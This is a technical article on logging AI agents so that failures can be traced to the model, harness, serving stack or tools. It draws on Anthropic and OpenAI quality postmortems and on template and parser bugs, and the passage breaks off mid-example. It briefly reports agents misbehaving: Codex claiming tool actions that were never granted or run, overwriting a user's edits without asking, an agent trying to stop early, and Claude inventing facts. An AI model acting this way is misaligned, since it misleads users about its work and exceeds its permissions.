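# Logging AI agents so that failures can be traced to the model or the scaffold

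## What are the parts of a deployed agent, and what does it mean to blame one of them?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by editing files, running commands, browsing websites or calling other services. The model is a set of trained weights that turn a sequence of text fragments into probabilities for the next fragment. The software around it, called the harness (some researchers write "scaffold"), builds the prompts, reads the outputs, runs the tools and manages the history. The serving stack is the servers and code that carry a request from the harness to the hardware where the model runs. The environment is what the agent acts on, such as files, shells and websites.

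When an agent fails, the user sees a broken build, a wrong refund or a task that stopped halfway, and any of these parts could have caused it. Failure attribution means determining which component caused the failure, and at which step. The fix depends on the answer, because a developer can patch a harness, but changing how a model behaves usually takes more training. If an agent deletes a database, it also matters whether the model chose the command or the harness supplied the wrong path.

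### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Suppose a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Before the user's message, the harness inserts a description of the sandbox, the user's standing instructions, and the working directory and shell type, in that order. It also adds tool definitions and base instructions, then sends everything to the model's API in one HTTP request. The raw request is the exact bytes and parameters it sends.

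The server then builds the prompt by adding its own system message and setting the order of the opening items, so the prompt differs from the raw request. The serving stack converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index entries in the model's vocabulary, often a word or part of one. The model computes probabilities for the next token, sampling code picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the cycle repeats. The serving stack converts the sampled tokens back into text, and a parser sorts the text into a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to print the README. This parsing happens on the server for some APIs and in the harness for some agents.

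The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the history and sends the full history back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. Anthropic's guide to its agent software gives the example of fixing failing tests in one file, which takes four passes: the agent runs the tests and gets three failures; reads two files; edits one and runs the tests again; and reports success. Anthropic calls each pass a "turn". Bolin uses the same word for everything from the user's message to the final reply, so turn counts in logs from the two can't be compared directly. "Step" is a safer term for a single model call and the tools it triggers.

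### What the model has in front of it

Codex resends the whole history with every request. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that one call can hold, including both input and output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it is a million tokens on the company's newer models and 200,000 on older ones. Well before the limit, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which Anthropic calls context rot.

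Resending everything would be very expensive without prompt caching. The provider stores the computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same content. A change near the start prevents the provider from reusing the computation for anything after it. An early version of Codex missed the cache only because it listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order. Harness developers therefore prefer to add new messages rather than edit old ones, as Codex does when the working directory changes mid-session. This also helps investigators, because each prompt in an ordinary session starts with the entire previous prompt. If a prompt doesn't, something rewrote the history at that point.

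Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Anthropic returns this reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the harness has to store and send back with the next message. Anthropic bills for those tokens even when the API does not return the text. The API keeps old blocks in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models but strips them for earlier ones, so the same saved conversation can become two different inputs depending on the model.

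Compaction replaces a long history with a summary so the agent can keep working. In an example from Anthropic's *Context editing*, more than fifty exchanges totaling nearly 100,000 tokens shrink to two or three thousand tokens. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?*, a University of Washington analysis, found at least one compaction in 8.8% of 8,058 coding sessions (4.4% of Claude sessions and 17.4% of Codex sessions). The researchers inferred compactions from drops of at least 64,000 tokens near a session's peak, so smaller ones were not counted. About four in five of the counted compactions happened mid-loop, after a tool result rather than a user message.

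A harness can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own context window. The main agent receives only the sub-agent's final response, so any earlier errors don't appear in the main agent's history or in a log that covers only the main agent.

### Five places for a fault

The model can produce a bad continuation of a good prompt. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied bug reports from four open-source agent projects. In one bug report, Codex reported that it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never granted access to those tools, and the harness had no record of any such call.

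Faults in the serving stack are harder to spot from outside. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, defaults to 4,000 tokens of context on machines with less than 24 GiB of video memory, so a capable model run with that default will look forgetful. Ollama's *Context length* recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents and coding tools.

The harness can spoil good output from the model. Chen and colleagues describe a case in Gemini-CLI, Google's terminal agent, where the model wrote a valid commit message containing backticks. The harness passed the message through the shell, which treated the words between the backticks as a command and dropped them from the text.

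The tools and the environment are also parts of a deployed agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which CAPTCHAs and pop-ups stopped web agents, and cites evaluations where errors in tool use accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Not all of these errors can be blamed on the environment, since a malformed call from the model is also a tool error. The environment is also hard to separate from the harness, because the code that launches a command is part of the harness but whatever the command touches is part of the environment.

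People tend to forget that the task instructions are also a layer of the agent. Kirgis and colleagues report a benchmark whose instructions on when to abstain conflicted with the harness's prompts. This conflict lowered accuracy even though every component worked as built. The model receives instructions from the benchmark or user, the harness, and the model's provider, and any one party may not have the full set.

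### Three questions inside "whose fault?"

Even with a complete log, two competent engineers can disagree about blame because they are answering different questions. One is asking which part deviated from its specification, and the other is asking what change would have prevented the failure. A manager with a budget mostly cares which part is cheapest to repair.

A small bug in LangChain, a framework for building agents, shows that the three questions can have different answers. The harness asked a model for a plain YES or NO, and the model returned "Not relevant (NO)". Chen and colleagues report that the developers fixed this by loosening the parser. The model deviated, because it did not follow a clear instruction. Either a model that followed the instruction or a less strict parser would have prevented the failure. The easiest repair was in the harness. All three answers are correct, and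 a report that gives only one of them as "the cause" will mislead a reader who had another question in mind.

Deviation from a specification is the clearest notion of blame where a specification exists. For example, one can check whether a file-editing tool wrote the requested text. Models seldom have specifications this exact, and the only specification for much of what an agent does is the prompt, which may be vague.

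Blaming the part whose change would have prevented the failure doesn't require a specification, but it does require an experiment, or at least a confident guess about its result. Several parts nearly always qualify, and the timing of the change matters too. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) frames failure analysis as determining whether the agent failed, why, and at what point the failure became inevitable. A bad decision at step 5 may not show until step 60, and a change at step 59 might be too late to help.

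The easiest repair depends on who is making it. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) defines harness repair as changing parts such as prompts, tool specifications and orchestration code while leaving the model's weights alone. A company that builds on somebody else's model can often make only this kind of repair. A laboratory that trains its own model can change either the model or the harness, and its users may disagree with its choice. When Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking, the user proposed that the harness check file versions before applying a patch. An OpenAI developer answered that they had tried this, and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level."

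Chen and colleagues collected 255 bugs that appear only when a particular model response meets a particular harness. Users pointed to the harness and developers to the model in only 19 of them. Far more often, in 116 cases, developers took part without settling on where to make the repair. They merged a harness fix in 62 cases and named the model in 39. Users proposed a harness fix or complained about the harness in 168. Indecision is probably less common across all bugs, because this sample includes only those that neither the model nor the harness explains alone.

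### An agent that forgets its own edits

Chen and colleagues describe a Codex session in which a programmer asked the agent to change a set of files in a Java repository. The agent edited several of them, then ten minutes later, without crashing, it drew up a new plan as though it had only just started. They class this as a silent error, a wrong result that raises no exception or alert, and 108 of their 255 bugs were of that kind. At least four different causes would look the same to the programmer.

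Compaction may have dropped the edits, as it did in the Codex session. A developer can check this by reading the summary, which is in the first raw request after the compaction. Anthropic's agent software also emits an event named `compact_boundary`, but that event only records when the compaction happened. The summary is not always readable, because Codex now uses a server function that returns part of the compacted history as an encrypted item. A developer can save that item but can't check it for missing edits.

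The server may instead have truncated the input. The harness's log is then misleading, because it still holds the complete history. If the developer turns the feature on, Anthropic's API clears old tool results before the prompt reaches the model, and reports how many tool uses and tokens it cleared in the response's `applied_edits` field. By default it clears only the results and leaves the calls, so the text of an edit would remain but the tool's confirmation would not. OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents an option that drops items from the beginning of the conversation when the input is too long; the default is to return an error. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that this option took effect at about 75,000 tokens, far below the documented limit, though this is a single user's account. Ollama records truncation in its server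 log. A user's post, *OLLAMA and max_tokens etc*, reproduces a warning from December 2024 that the server was truncating a prompt of 2,527 tokens to fit a limit of 2,048.

Where a server reports no edits, an investigator can compare the number of tokens the harness sent with the number the server billed. But when caching is on, Anthropic splits the input count across three fields, so anyone who reads only `input_tokens` will mistake an intact prompt for a truncated one.

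If the file write failed, the agent may have reasonably started again because it found the files unchanged, not because it had forgotten anything. Comparing the workspace immediately before and after the edit shows whether the write failed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a copy of each affected file before an edit, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The files also have to be recorded just after the edit, because by the end of the session a later command may have reverted a successful write.

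That leaves the model, which may have ignored edits that were plainly in its prompt. Confirming this requires the prompt as the model received it at the step where the new plan appeared, which customers of a hosted model don't normally have. Their closest substitute is the raw request for that step, together with a response that lists no server-side edits. Even a clear result doesn't settle how to prevent the failure, because context rot may have played a part and the same model might have picked up the same edits from a prompt a tenth as long.

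Information lost in compaction can be the model's fault, even though compaction looks like the easiest of the four to blame on the harness. In Anthropic's client-side version, a model writes the summary, under default instructions to include the files "created, modified, or analyzed (with paths)". If the summary omits them, the model has deviated from its instructions. That model may not be the agent's main one, since developers can assign summaries to a cheaper model. A higher threshold for compaction or a better summarizer might have prevented the loss. The easiest fix is probably for the harness to attach the list of edited files from its own tool log to every summary, and anyone who later counted merged fixes would count that one as a harness fault.

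## How did laboratories trace complaints about quality to their causes?

A laboratory usually starts with many users who feel that a product has got worse, few of whom can supply a session that proves it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published three investigations of such complaints. Each time, the company's own test results looked normal while users complained, and several unrelated faults overlapped.

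### Claude in August and September 2025

In August 2025 users began to report bad or inconsistent answers from Claude. Some found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, others got syntax errors in code, and many saw nothing wrong. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic's account of the episode, McAllister (2025) attributed the problems to three bugs in the serving stack. Other possible explanations were ordinary variation and Anthropic quietly serving something weaker at busy times. McAllister denied the second, writing that the company never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

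The oldest was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers for a context window of a million tokens, and from August 5 its router sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to those servers by mistake. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so after one misrouted request, a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same place. One user could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague on the same model had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

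A fault this rare barely changes the overall failure rate. Suppose misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than the rest. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the overall rate would rise by 0.16 points, too little for an ordinary benchmark run to detect. With 16% misrouted, it would rise by 3.2 points. Comparing platforms was more informative. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. When the same model does worse on one platform than on another, the weights are unlikely to be the cause.

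The corrupted output came from a bad configuration that Anthropic put on its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, on August 25. Anthropic also runs Claude on NVIDIA and Amazon hardware. An error during token generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, which produced the foreign characters and the broken code. Engineers identified the problem and rolled the configuration back on September 2. Of the three bugs, this one was the easiest to see in the output, since a test can search an English answer for Thai characters. Anthropic has added such a test to its deployment process.

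The compiler bug was harder to pin down. To pick a token, Claude's sampling code keeps the most probable candidates, up to a cumulative probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them. Finding those candidates means ranking a vocabulary whose probabilities are spread over tens of chips. This kind of selection can take longer than the arithmetic before it, and *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) gives an example in which a two-stage selection algorithm took nine times as long as a matrix multiplication on a TPU. Anthropic therefore used an approximate "top-k" operation, which finds the k largest values quickly but can make mistakes among the least probable tokens. Because of the bug, it sometimes dropped the most probable token instead. If the model correctly gave 95% to a closing bracket, the sampler could drop the bracket and choose from the other 5%, so the user would receive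 a wrong token even though the model had computed the right one.

Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024, when tokens vanished at temperature zero, the setting at which the sampler should always take the most probable token. The model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the chips work natively in 32 bits, and the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations could then rank different tokens highest, and the top token could disappear. Engineers added a workaround. On August 26 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the worse bug in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

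A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, so a prompt could fail because of other users' requests in the same batch. The user's own log wouldn't show this. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The engineers eventually published a short program that demonstrates the bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn's objection that the program only prints its results, so it can't serve as an automated test against a recurrence. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5, its smaller model. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as a precaution, so Sonnet 4 was probably affected, though this is unconfirmed.

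Tracing the complaints took weeks, partly because Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline. One reason they missed it was that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). An agent that writes a stray character into a source file may see the compiler error and repair the line, leaving a pass-or-fail score unchanged. Privacy rules also prevented engineers from freely opening users' conversations, especially those that nobody had submitted as feedback, which contained most of the failing requests. Anthropic also lacked a dependable way to match complaints to recent infrastructure changes. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change.

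Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company diagnosed the problems in stages. On September 9, it listed two faults as resolved, thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped isolate them, and continued investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the compiler bug and announced that it had found the root causes.

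### OpenAI looks for one large cause

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex from around September 15, 2025, when it launched the gpt-5-codex model. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of the Codex team, reported that neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics showed a decline. The timing suggested that the new model was the cause, but the harness, the API and the way people used Codex had also been changing in the same weeks and could explain the complaints too.

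The team first rebuilt the harness's `/feedback` command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the hardware that had run it. Soon they were sorting more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved its employees onto the same setup as outside customers and removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn code on for some users and off for others. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so two customers who thought they were using the same product might have been running different code. But because OpenAI removed so many flags at once, nobody could have said which one was responsible if the complaints had stopped.

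A small group then spent a working week, free of other duties, proposing causes and testing them one at a time. OpenAI trained statistical models to test the hardware, relating hourly user retention to the serving cluster, chip type, harness version, operating system, time of day and subscription plan. People stop using a tool for many reasons, so a correlation with one chip type would be weak evidence alone. The team also ran the same evaluations on every type of hardware. Some of the older machines did slightly worse, and OpenAI retired them. Tibo doesn't say how much worse they did.

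To check whether the API had changed the model's input, engineers compared the raw token values reaching the model across API versions spanning several months. They found two extra newline characters around the list of tools, a difference that probably wouldn't be visible in a readable transcript. After further analysis, which Tibo doesn't describe, they judged the newlines harmless. They found no larger difference, which made the API a much less likely cause of the complaints.

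Some users saw Codex change language partway through an answer. In Tibo's example, an English explanation of a codebase ends in Korean. The team traced these reports to a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens the sampler can choose so that the output follows a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and the model continued them badly. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A few weeks earlier, Claude had produced Thai and Chinese characters for a different reason, a misconfigured server.

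Compaction accounted for more of the problems users noticed. A growing share of sessions used it, and OpenAI confirmed in evaluations that performance fell with each additional compaction in a session. Average quality could therefore drop as compaction became more common, even if nobody had changed the model or the harness. The harness had also been summarizing its own earlier summaries, and OpenAI changed this. Users were also connecting more outside tools, while simple setups did better in OpenAI's evaluations.

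OpenAI traced two other complaints to the model's behavior. When Codex failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which is risky if something interrupts the agent between the two steps. OpenAI planned to have the harness limit dangerous sequences of edits first, and later to train this behavior out of future models. Users also said that tasks took too long, although server latency had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying commands with longer and longer timeouts. Tibo said this happened because OpenAI had designed the model to be persistent.

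The team also ruled out several possible causes. It evaluated every harness version from 0.40 onward and found the expected gains and no regression. Web search and two months of prompt changes had made no difference, and errors in setting the working directory were no more common than before. The team concluded that shifts in behavior and several smaller faults had together produced the complaints, and that no single large problem explained a consistent decline.

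### The fault that the search missed

Ten weeks later an outside user, johnzfitch, found another cause. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a security measure that OpenAI added to the Codex harness on September 30, 2025 and shipped the next day in version 0.43. The measure deleted every environment variable whose name began with `LD_` or `DYLD_` before the main program started. Operating systems use these variables to find shared libraries, including the ones that speed up numerical work. Even if a scientist set the library path correctly in a terminal, it was missing from every command that Codex ran.

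The commands usually slowed down rather than crashed, because the system used another library or ran without the GPU. In johnzfitch's test, a matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds with the variables missing and 0.239 seconds with them restored. The write-up also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some GPU workloads, but in less detail. Codex deleted the variables without warning and before most of its logging had begun, so even a complete Codex log would have shown only a slow command.

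On January 8, 2026, johnzfitch reported this in issue 8945, with a short test that printed the variables from inside Codex. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In the commit message, *fix: remove existing process hardening from Codex CLI*, OpenAI acknowledged that removing the variables "can cause significant performance issues" and explained that it had started removing them as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem.

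OpenAI's October investigation evaluated versions from before and after the change. Those evaluations would have caught the fault only on a machine that relied on the deleted variables, and a standard test machine probably doesn't. Employees using the public release could also miss it, because their computers weren't set up like a research cluster. Whether a bug appears can also depend on the build. An earlier bug in the same startup code, which OpenAI repaired in *fix: pre-main hardening logic must tolerate non-UTF-8 env vars*, appeared in release builds but not in the builds developers use.

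The October conclusion still holds after this, but less strongly. The deleted variables can't explain complaints from before October 1, and deleting them made no difference to people who never set them. Those who did set them saw a large and consistent decline, though nobody has published a count of these users. An investigation that looks for one cause behind everyone's complaints can miss a severe fault that affects only a small group. The finding on timeouts also looks less secure now. An agent whose commands had become eleven times slower for no apparent reason would hit its time limits and retry with longer ones, as the persistent model did in the feedback sessions. It is unknown whether any of those sessions came from affected machines.

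### Claude Code in spring 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating new complaints, this time about Claude Code. At first it struggled to distinguish them from ordinary feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on April 23, traced the decline to three changes in the product around the model. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like one vague decline.

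On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. The harness sends this setting with each request to control how much the model reasons before it acts. At high effort the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but greatly shortened the waits. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it on medium, and on April 7 the company reversed the change. Anthropic had announced the new default inside the product, so the cause was not hidden, but the company had misjudged how much the lost reasoning would matter to users.

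The second change did contain a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the cached copy of the prompt had expired and the servers had to process the whole history again. To reduce this work, Anthropic decided on March 26 to clear old reasoning from such sessions once, when the user returned. Because of the bug, the harness instead had the API discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude's edits and commands stayed in its context, but more and more of the reasoning behind them was missing. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits unexpectedly fast, which had looked like a separate complaint about billing.

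Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for Anthropic's engineers to find. One was an internal test of message queuing on the servers, which ran only for staff and made the bug hard to reproduce in their sessions. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even on the public build. An engineer who suspected the internal build was hiding the bug could therefore have tested the public build, seen nothing, and reasonably dropped the idea. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it had already passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm it, and they fixed it on April 10.

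Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. The test covered only one known bug and did not measure the rate of false alarms.

The last change was an instruction to be brief. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so on April 16 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation), using a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. With enough evaluations, one is likely to show a drop by chance, so the result is more persuasive because it appeared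 in both models. Anthropic did not publish the evaluation's name or margin of error.

Some users had a simpler theory, that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. The company told Fortune (2026) that compute was a constraint across the industry and that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes. Both can be true, since lower effort and shorter histories save computation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who thought "latency" was an excuse for cutting costs. Request logs can show what a company changed and when, but not why it wanted the change.

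InfoQ also collected complaints that the postmortem does not resolve. Users said that Claude Code used the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only with verbose logging on. One person reported that the brevity instruction was still in the prompt after its announced removal. InfoQ treats that person's success with a workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one user's experience, with no comparison, is weak evidence. A captured request from an updated copy of Claude Code would show whether the instruction was still there.

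### What 6,852 session files could show

While Anthropic was searching for the cause, an outside audit appeared, credited by InfoQ to Stella Laurenzo. benvanik (2026) posted the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had produced it from the user's own data. The audit covers 6,852 Claude Code session files from four projects, dated January 30 to April 1, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

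The tool calls are its best evidence, because the log files record them directly. Up to February 12 the agent read 6.6 files for each edit, but between March 8 and March 23 it read only 2.0. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These figures show precisely how much less the agent read before editing, and Anthropic's September 2025 evaluations had produced nothing comparable.

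The cause was harder to find in those files. The decline began in mid-February, before any of the three faults that Anthropic later admitted. The data end a week after the bug that cleared reasoning and two weeks before the brevity instruction, so InfoQ goes too far in matching the audit's symptoms to all three causes. The user also ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February but five, ten or more in early March, across more projects. A different mix of tasks could alter the ratio of reads to edits without any change in Claude. Some of the audit's other numbers are weaker. It counts 173 times after March 8 when a script caught the agent trying to stop early, and none before, but the user wrote the script in response to those incidents. It also lists 5,608 user prompts for February but only 1,498 API requests. Every prompt needs at least one request, so the February request count must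 be incomplete and the claimed eightyfold rise in March is unreliable.

The audit's leading explanation was a setting that removed reasoning text from the session files in early March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting only hid the text and did not change the reasoning. The audit estimated the length of the reasoning from the length of the signature on each block, since the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971 in the 7,146 blocks that contained both reasoning text and a signature. By that estimate, the reasoning in a typical block had shrunk by about two thirds in late February, before the text disappeared. Cherny did not dispute the drop but pointed to the lower effort default and to "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 on February 9 and lets the model set the length of its reasoning.

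An outsider with good logs detected a real change but picked the wrong cause, because the files did not explain the settings responsible. The audit's argument that Anthropic was rationing reasoning has the same weakness. The audit found that reasoning length varied more by hour after early March and inferred that Anthropic was adjusting it to server load. But a model that chooses its own reasoning length would also produce uneven figures, and the highest hourly value is based on 13 blocks.

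Anthropic could use its records to distinguish some of these explanations. When a user supplied the IDs of five sessions, Cherny read the transcripts and checked the telemetry, which showed high effort on every request and so ruled out the lowered default. Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, including a software version and part of a commit identifier, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning and suggested turning it off. One user in the discussion reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the sessions tried it and soon had similar bad results.

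The model's role is therefore less settled than the postmortem suggests. Willison (2026) concluded from the postmortem that the harness was to blame, not the models. This is fair for the three changes that Anthropic listed, but the list does not include how long the model thinks under adaptive thinking, which the model itself determines.

Laboratories seldom publish the date they understood a fault, so the last column below shows the time from the fault's release to its first fix or rollback. For the deleted library paths, it shows the time from release to the outside report.

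| Fault | Layer | Misleading symptom | Decisive evidence | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | Serving stack: routing | Some users had bad sessions while others had none | Detailed user reports, later linked to a load-balancing change | 30 |
| Corrupted output on TPUs | Serving stack: configuration | Claude seemed to slip into Thai or Chinese | Not published; rollback ended the fault on Sonnet 4 | 8 |
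| Approximate top-k bug | Serving stack: compiler | The same prompt worked once and then failed | A short program that reproduced the wrong selection | 9–10 |
| Constrained-sampling bug | Serving stack: sampling | Codex changed language mid-answer | Reported sessions matched to the bug | Start date unpublished |
| Repeated compaction | Harness | The model seemed to have got worse | Evaluations by number of compactions | Gradual |
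| Deleted library paths | Harness: startup code | Slow commands and timeouts | Variables printed from inside Codex | 99 |
| Lower default effort | Harness: setting | The model seemed less intelligent | User feedback on a known change | 34 |
| Reasoning cleared every turn | Harness: context management | Forgetfulness; limits used up quickly | Root cause confirmed after early failures to reproduce it | 15 |
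| Brevity instruction | Harness: system prompt | A general drop in coding quality | Ablation of the prompt, with a 3% drop on one evaluation | 4 |

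## What do raw requests and sampled tokens show that a readable transcript hides?

OpenAI's engineers found two stray newlines in Codex's prompts because they compared the tokens that reached the model rather than the conversations users could read. Most transcripts come from the harness's own copy of the conversation. The content changes form several times between that copy and the model, and software can damage it at each step without raising an error.

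To find where the damage happened, an investigator needs a record from before and after each change. Suppose a user asks an agent for the weather in New York. The harness stores the conversation as message objects, each with content and a role such as "user" or "tool", and packs them into the raw request. On the server, a chat template (a small program that ships with the model) turns the messages and tool definitions into one long string with special markers between the speakers. A tokenizer converts the string into the rendered token IDs. The next record is the sampled token IDs, ideally with a log-probability for each. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token, so 0 means certainty and −4.6 means about 1%. The last two records are the decoded text and the parsed tool call, which here is a call to the weather tool with "New York" as its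 argument.

| Records to compare | A mismatch points to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Message objects and raw request | Harness or session storage | Two processes save the same session and one erases the other's turn |
| Raw request and rendered tokens | Chat template, or truncation on the server | The prompt lacks the marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Rendered tokens and sampled tokens | Model, sampling code or a decoding constraint | The output ends in the middle of a word |
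| Sampled tokens and decoded text | Tokenizer | The text changes while the probabilities stay the same |
| Decoded text and parsed call | Parser | The parser discards a valid call |
| Parsed call and the call the harness received | Gateway or streaming code | Two calls arrive merged into one |

Five of these comparisons are mechanical, because the input determines the correct output. But comparing the rendered prompt tokens with the sampled tokens takes judgment, because a prompt has no single correct continuation.

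### Prompts that the server built wrongly

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and vLLM is a widely used open-source server for running such models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM. In a test of 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls through Moonshot's own API but only 218 on vLLM. Most of the missing calls had ended as ordinary text, which made the model look poor at judging when to use a tool.

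The engineer rendered the prompt by hand with the model's tokenizer and sent it to a lower-level endpoint, where vLLM applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared. Kimi's template needed a parameter to add the markers for the assistant's turn at the end of the prompt. Kimi's code accepted this parameter through a catch-all argument, but vLLM, as a security precaution, passes only arguments that a function names explicitly. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of answering the message.

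Other failures came from earlier assistant messages that contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty string into a list, and the template printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt. In both cases the raw request was fine, so a log that ended with the request would have made the model seem at fault.

Templates can also delete content by design. The default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop any reasoning that came before the last user message, according to LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026). That is reasonable in a chat, but some harnesses present terminal output as user messages, so every command the agent runs removes its earlier reasoning from the prompt. The harness's transcript still contains all of that reasoning.

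Crash reports miss most faults in tokenizers and text processing. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classified 705 failures that users of open models reported, and 431 of them were crashes. Of the 51 failures caused by tokenizer and text-processing defects, only 10 were crashes, and the other 41 produced wrong output.

### Calls that the parser loses

A server that fails to recognize a tool call usually returns a success code and an empty list of calls, exactly as it does when the model doesn't call a tool. Wang and Sang (2026) measured how much this can distort scores in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on simple function-calling tasks with the template and parser that the documentation for its model family recommends, and it scored 0.00. With a template and parser made for that model, the same weights scored 0.96.

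Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered none of 200 calls, while replacing both recovered 196. Testing only one change at a time would have made both parts seem fine and the model seem to be at fault. Larger models looked no better, because the server reported no calls at any size from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Over that range, the number of outputs per 100 that contained an unrecognized call rose from 0 to 80.

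The model wrote calls in one format and the parser expected another, so whoever paired them made the mistake. Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 stored outputs through the parser and found none that it should have accepted under its own rules, which suggests the parser itself had no bug. Repairing the mismatch raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636 on 115 simulated customer-service tasks. Solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance, so a fault that is clear in the records may not be what made a task fail.

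Kimi K2 on vLLM also had a parser problem. The parser expected call IDs such as `functions.search:2` and discarded the whole call when the model wrote `search:2`. The model tended to write IDs like this when the history contained IDs in that style from another system. Moonshot's API renames old IDs before the model receives them, so its customers didn't have the problem.

Some parser faults depend on the content of the call. vLLM acknowledges in its documentation that the parser for Kimi K3, a later model, can't distinguish a real closing marker from the same characters inside an argument. An agent that edits documentation about that format could trigger this fault. Some parsers also silently correct invalid JSON, according to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, so a valid tool call in the transcript doesn't prove that the model wrote one.

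Many companies put a gateway between the harness and several model providers, and the gateway needs its own records. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026), who both work for a gateway company, describe two faults that returned success codes throughout. The first can occur when a model makes several tool calls at once. The server streams the calls in fragments, each numbered to show which call it belongs to. A gateway that handles each fragment in isolation can corrupt the numbers, and the client then joins two valid calls into broken JSON. In the second, two processes read the same conversation history, each added a turn and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the earlier turn. The next prompt was missing part of the conversation, and the only symptom was a slightly worse answer.

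### One malformed call, two verdicts

Suppose a transcript shows an agent calling a file-writing tool with the arguments `{"path": "notes.md", "text": "Close it with }`, followed by a JSON error. The model appears to have left the string unfinished.

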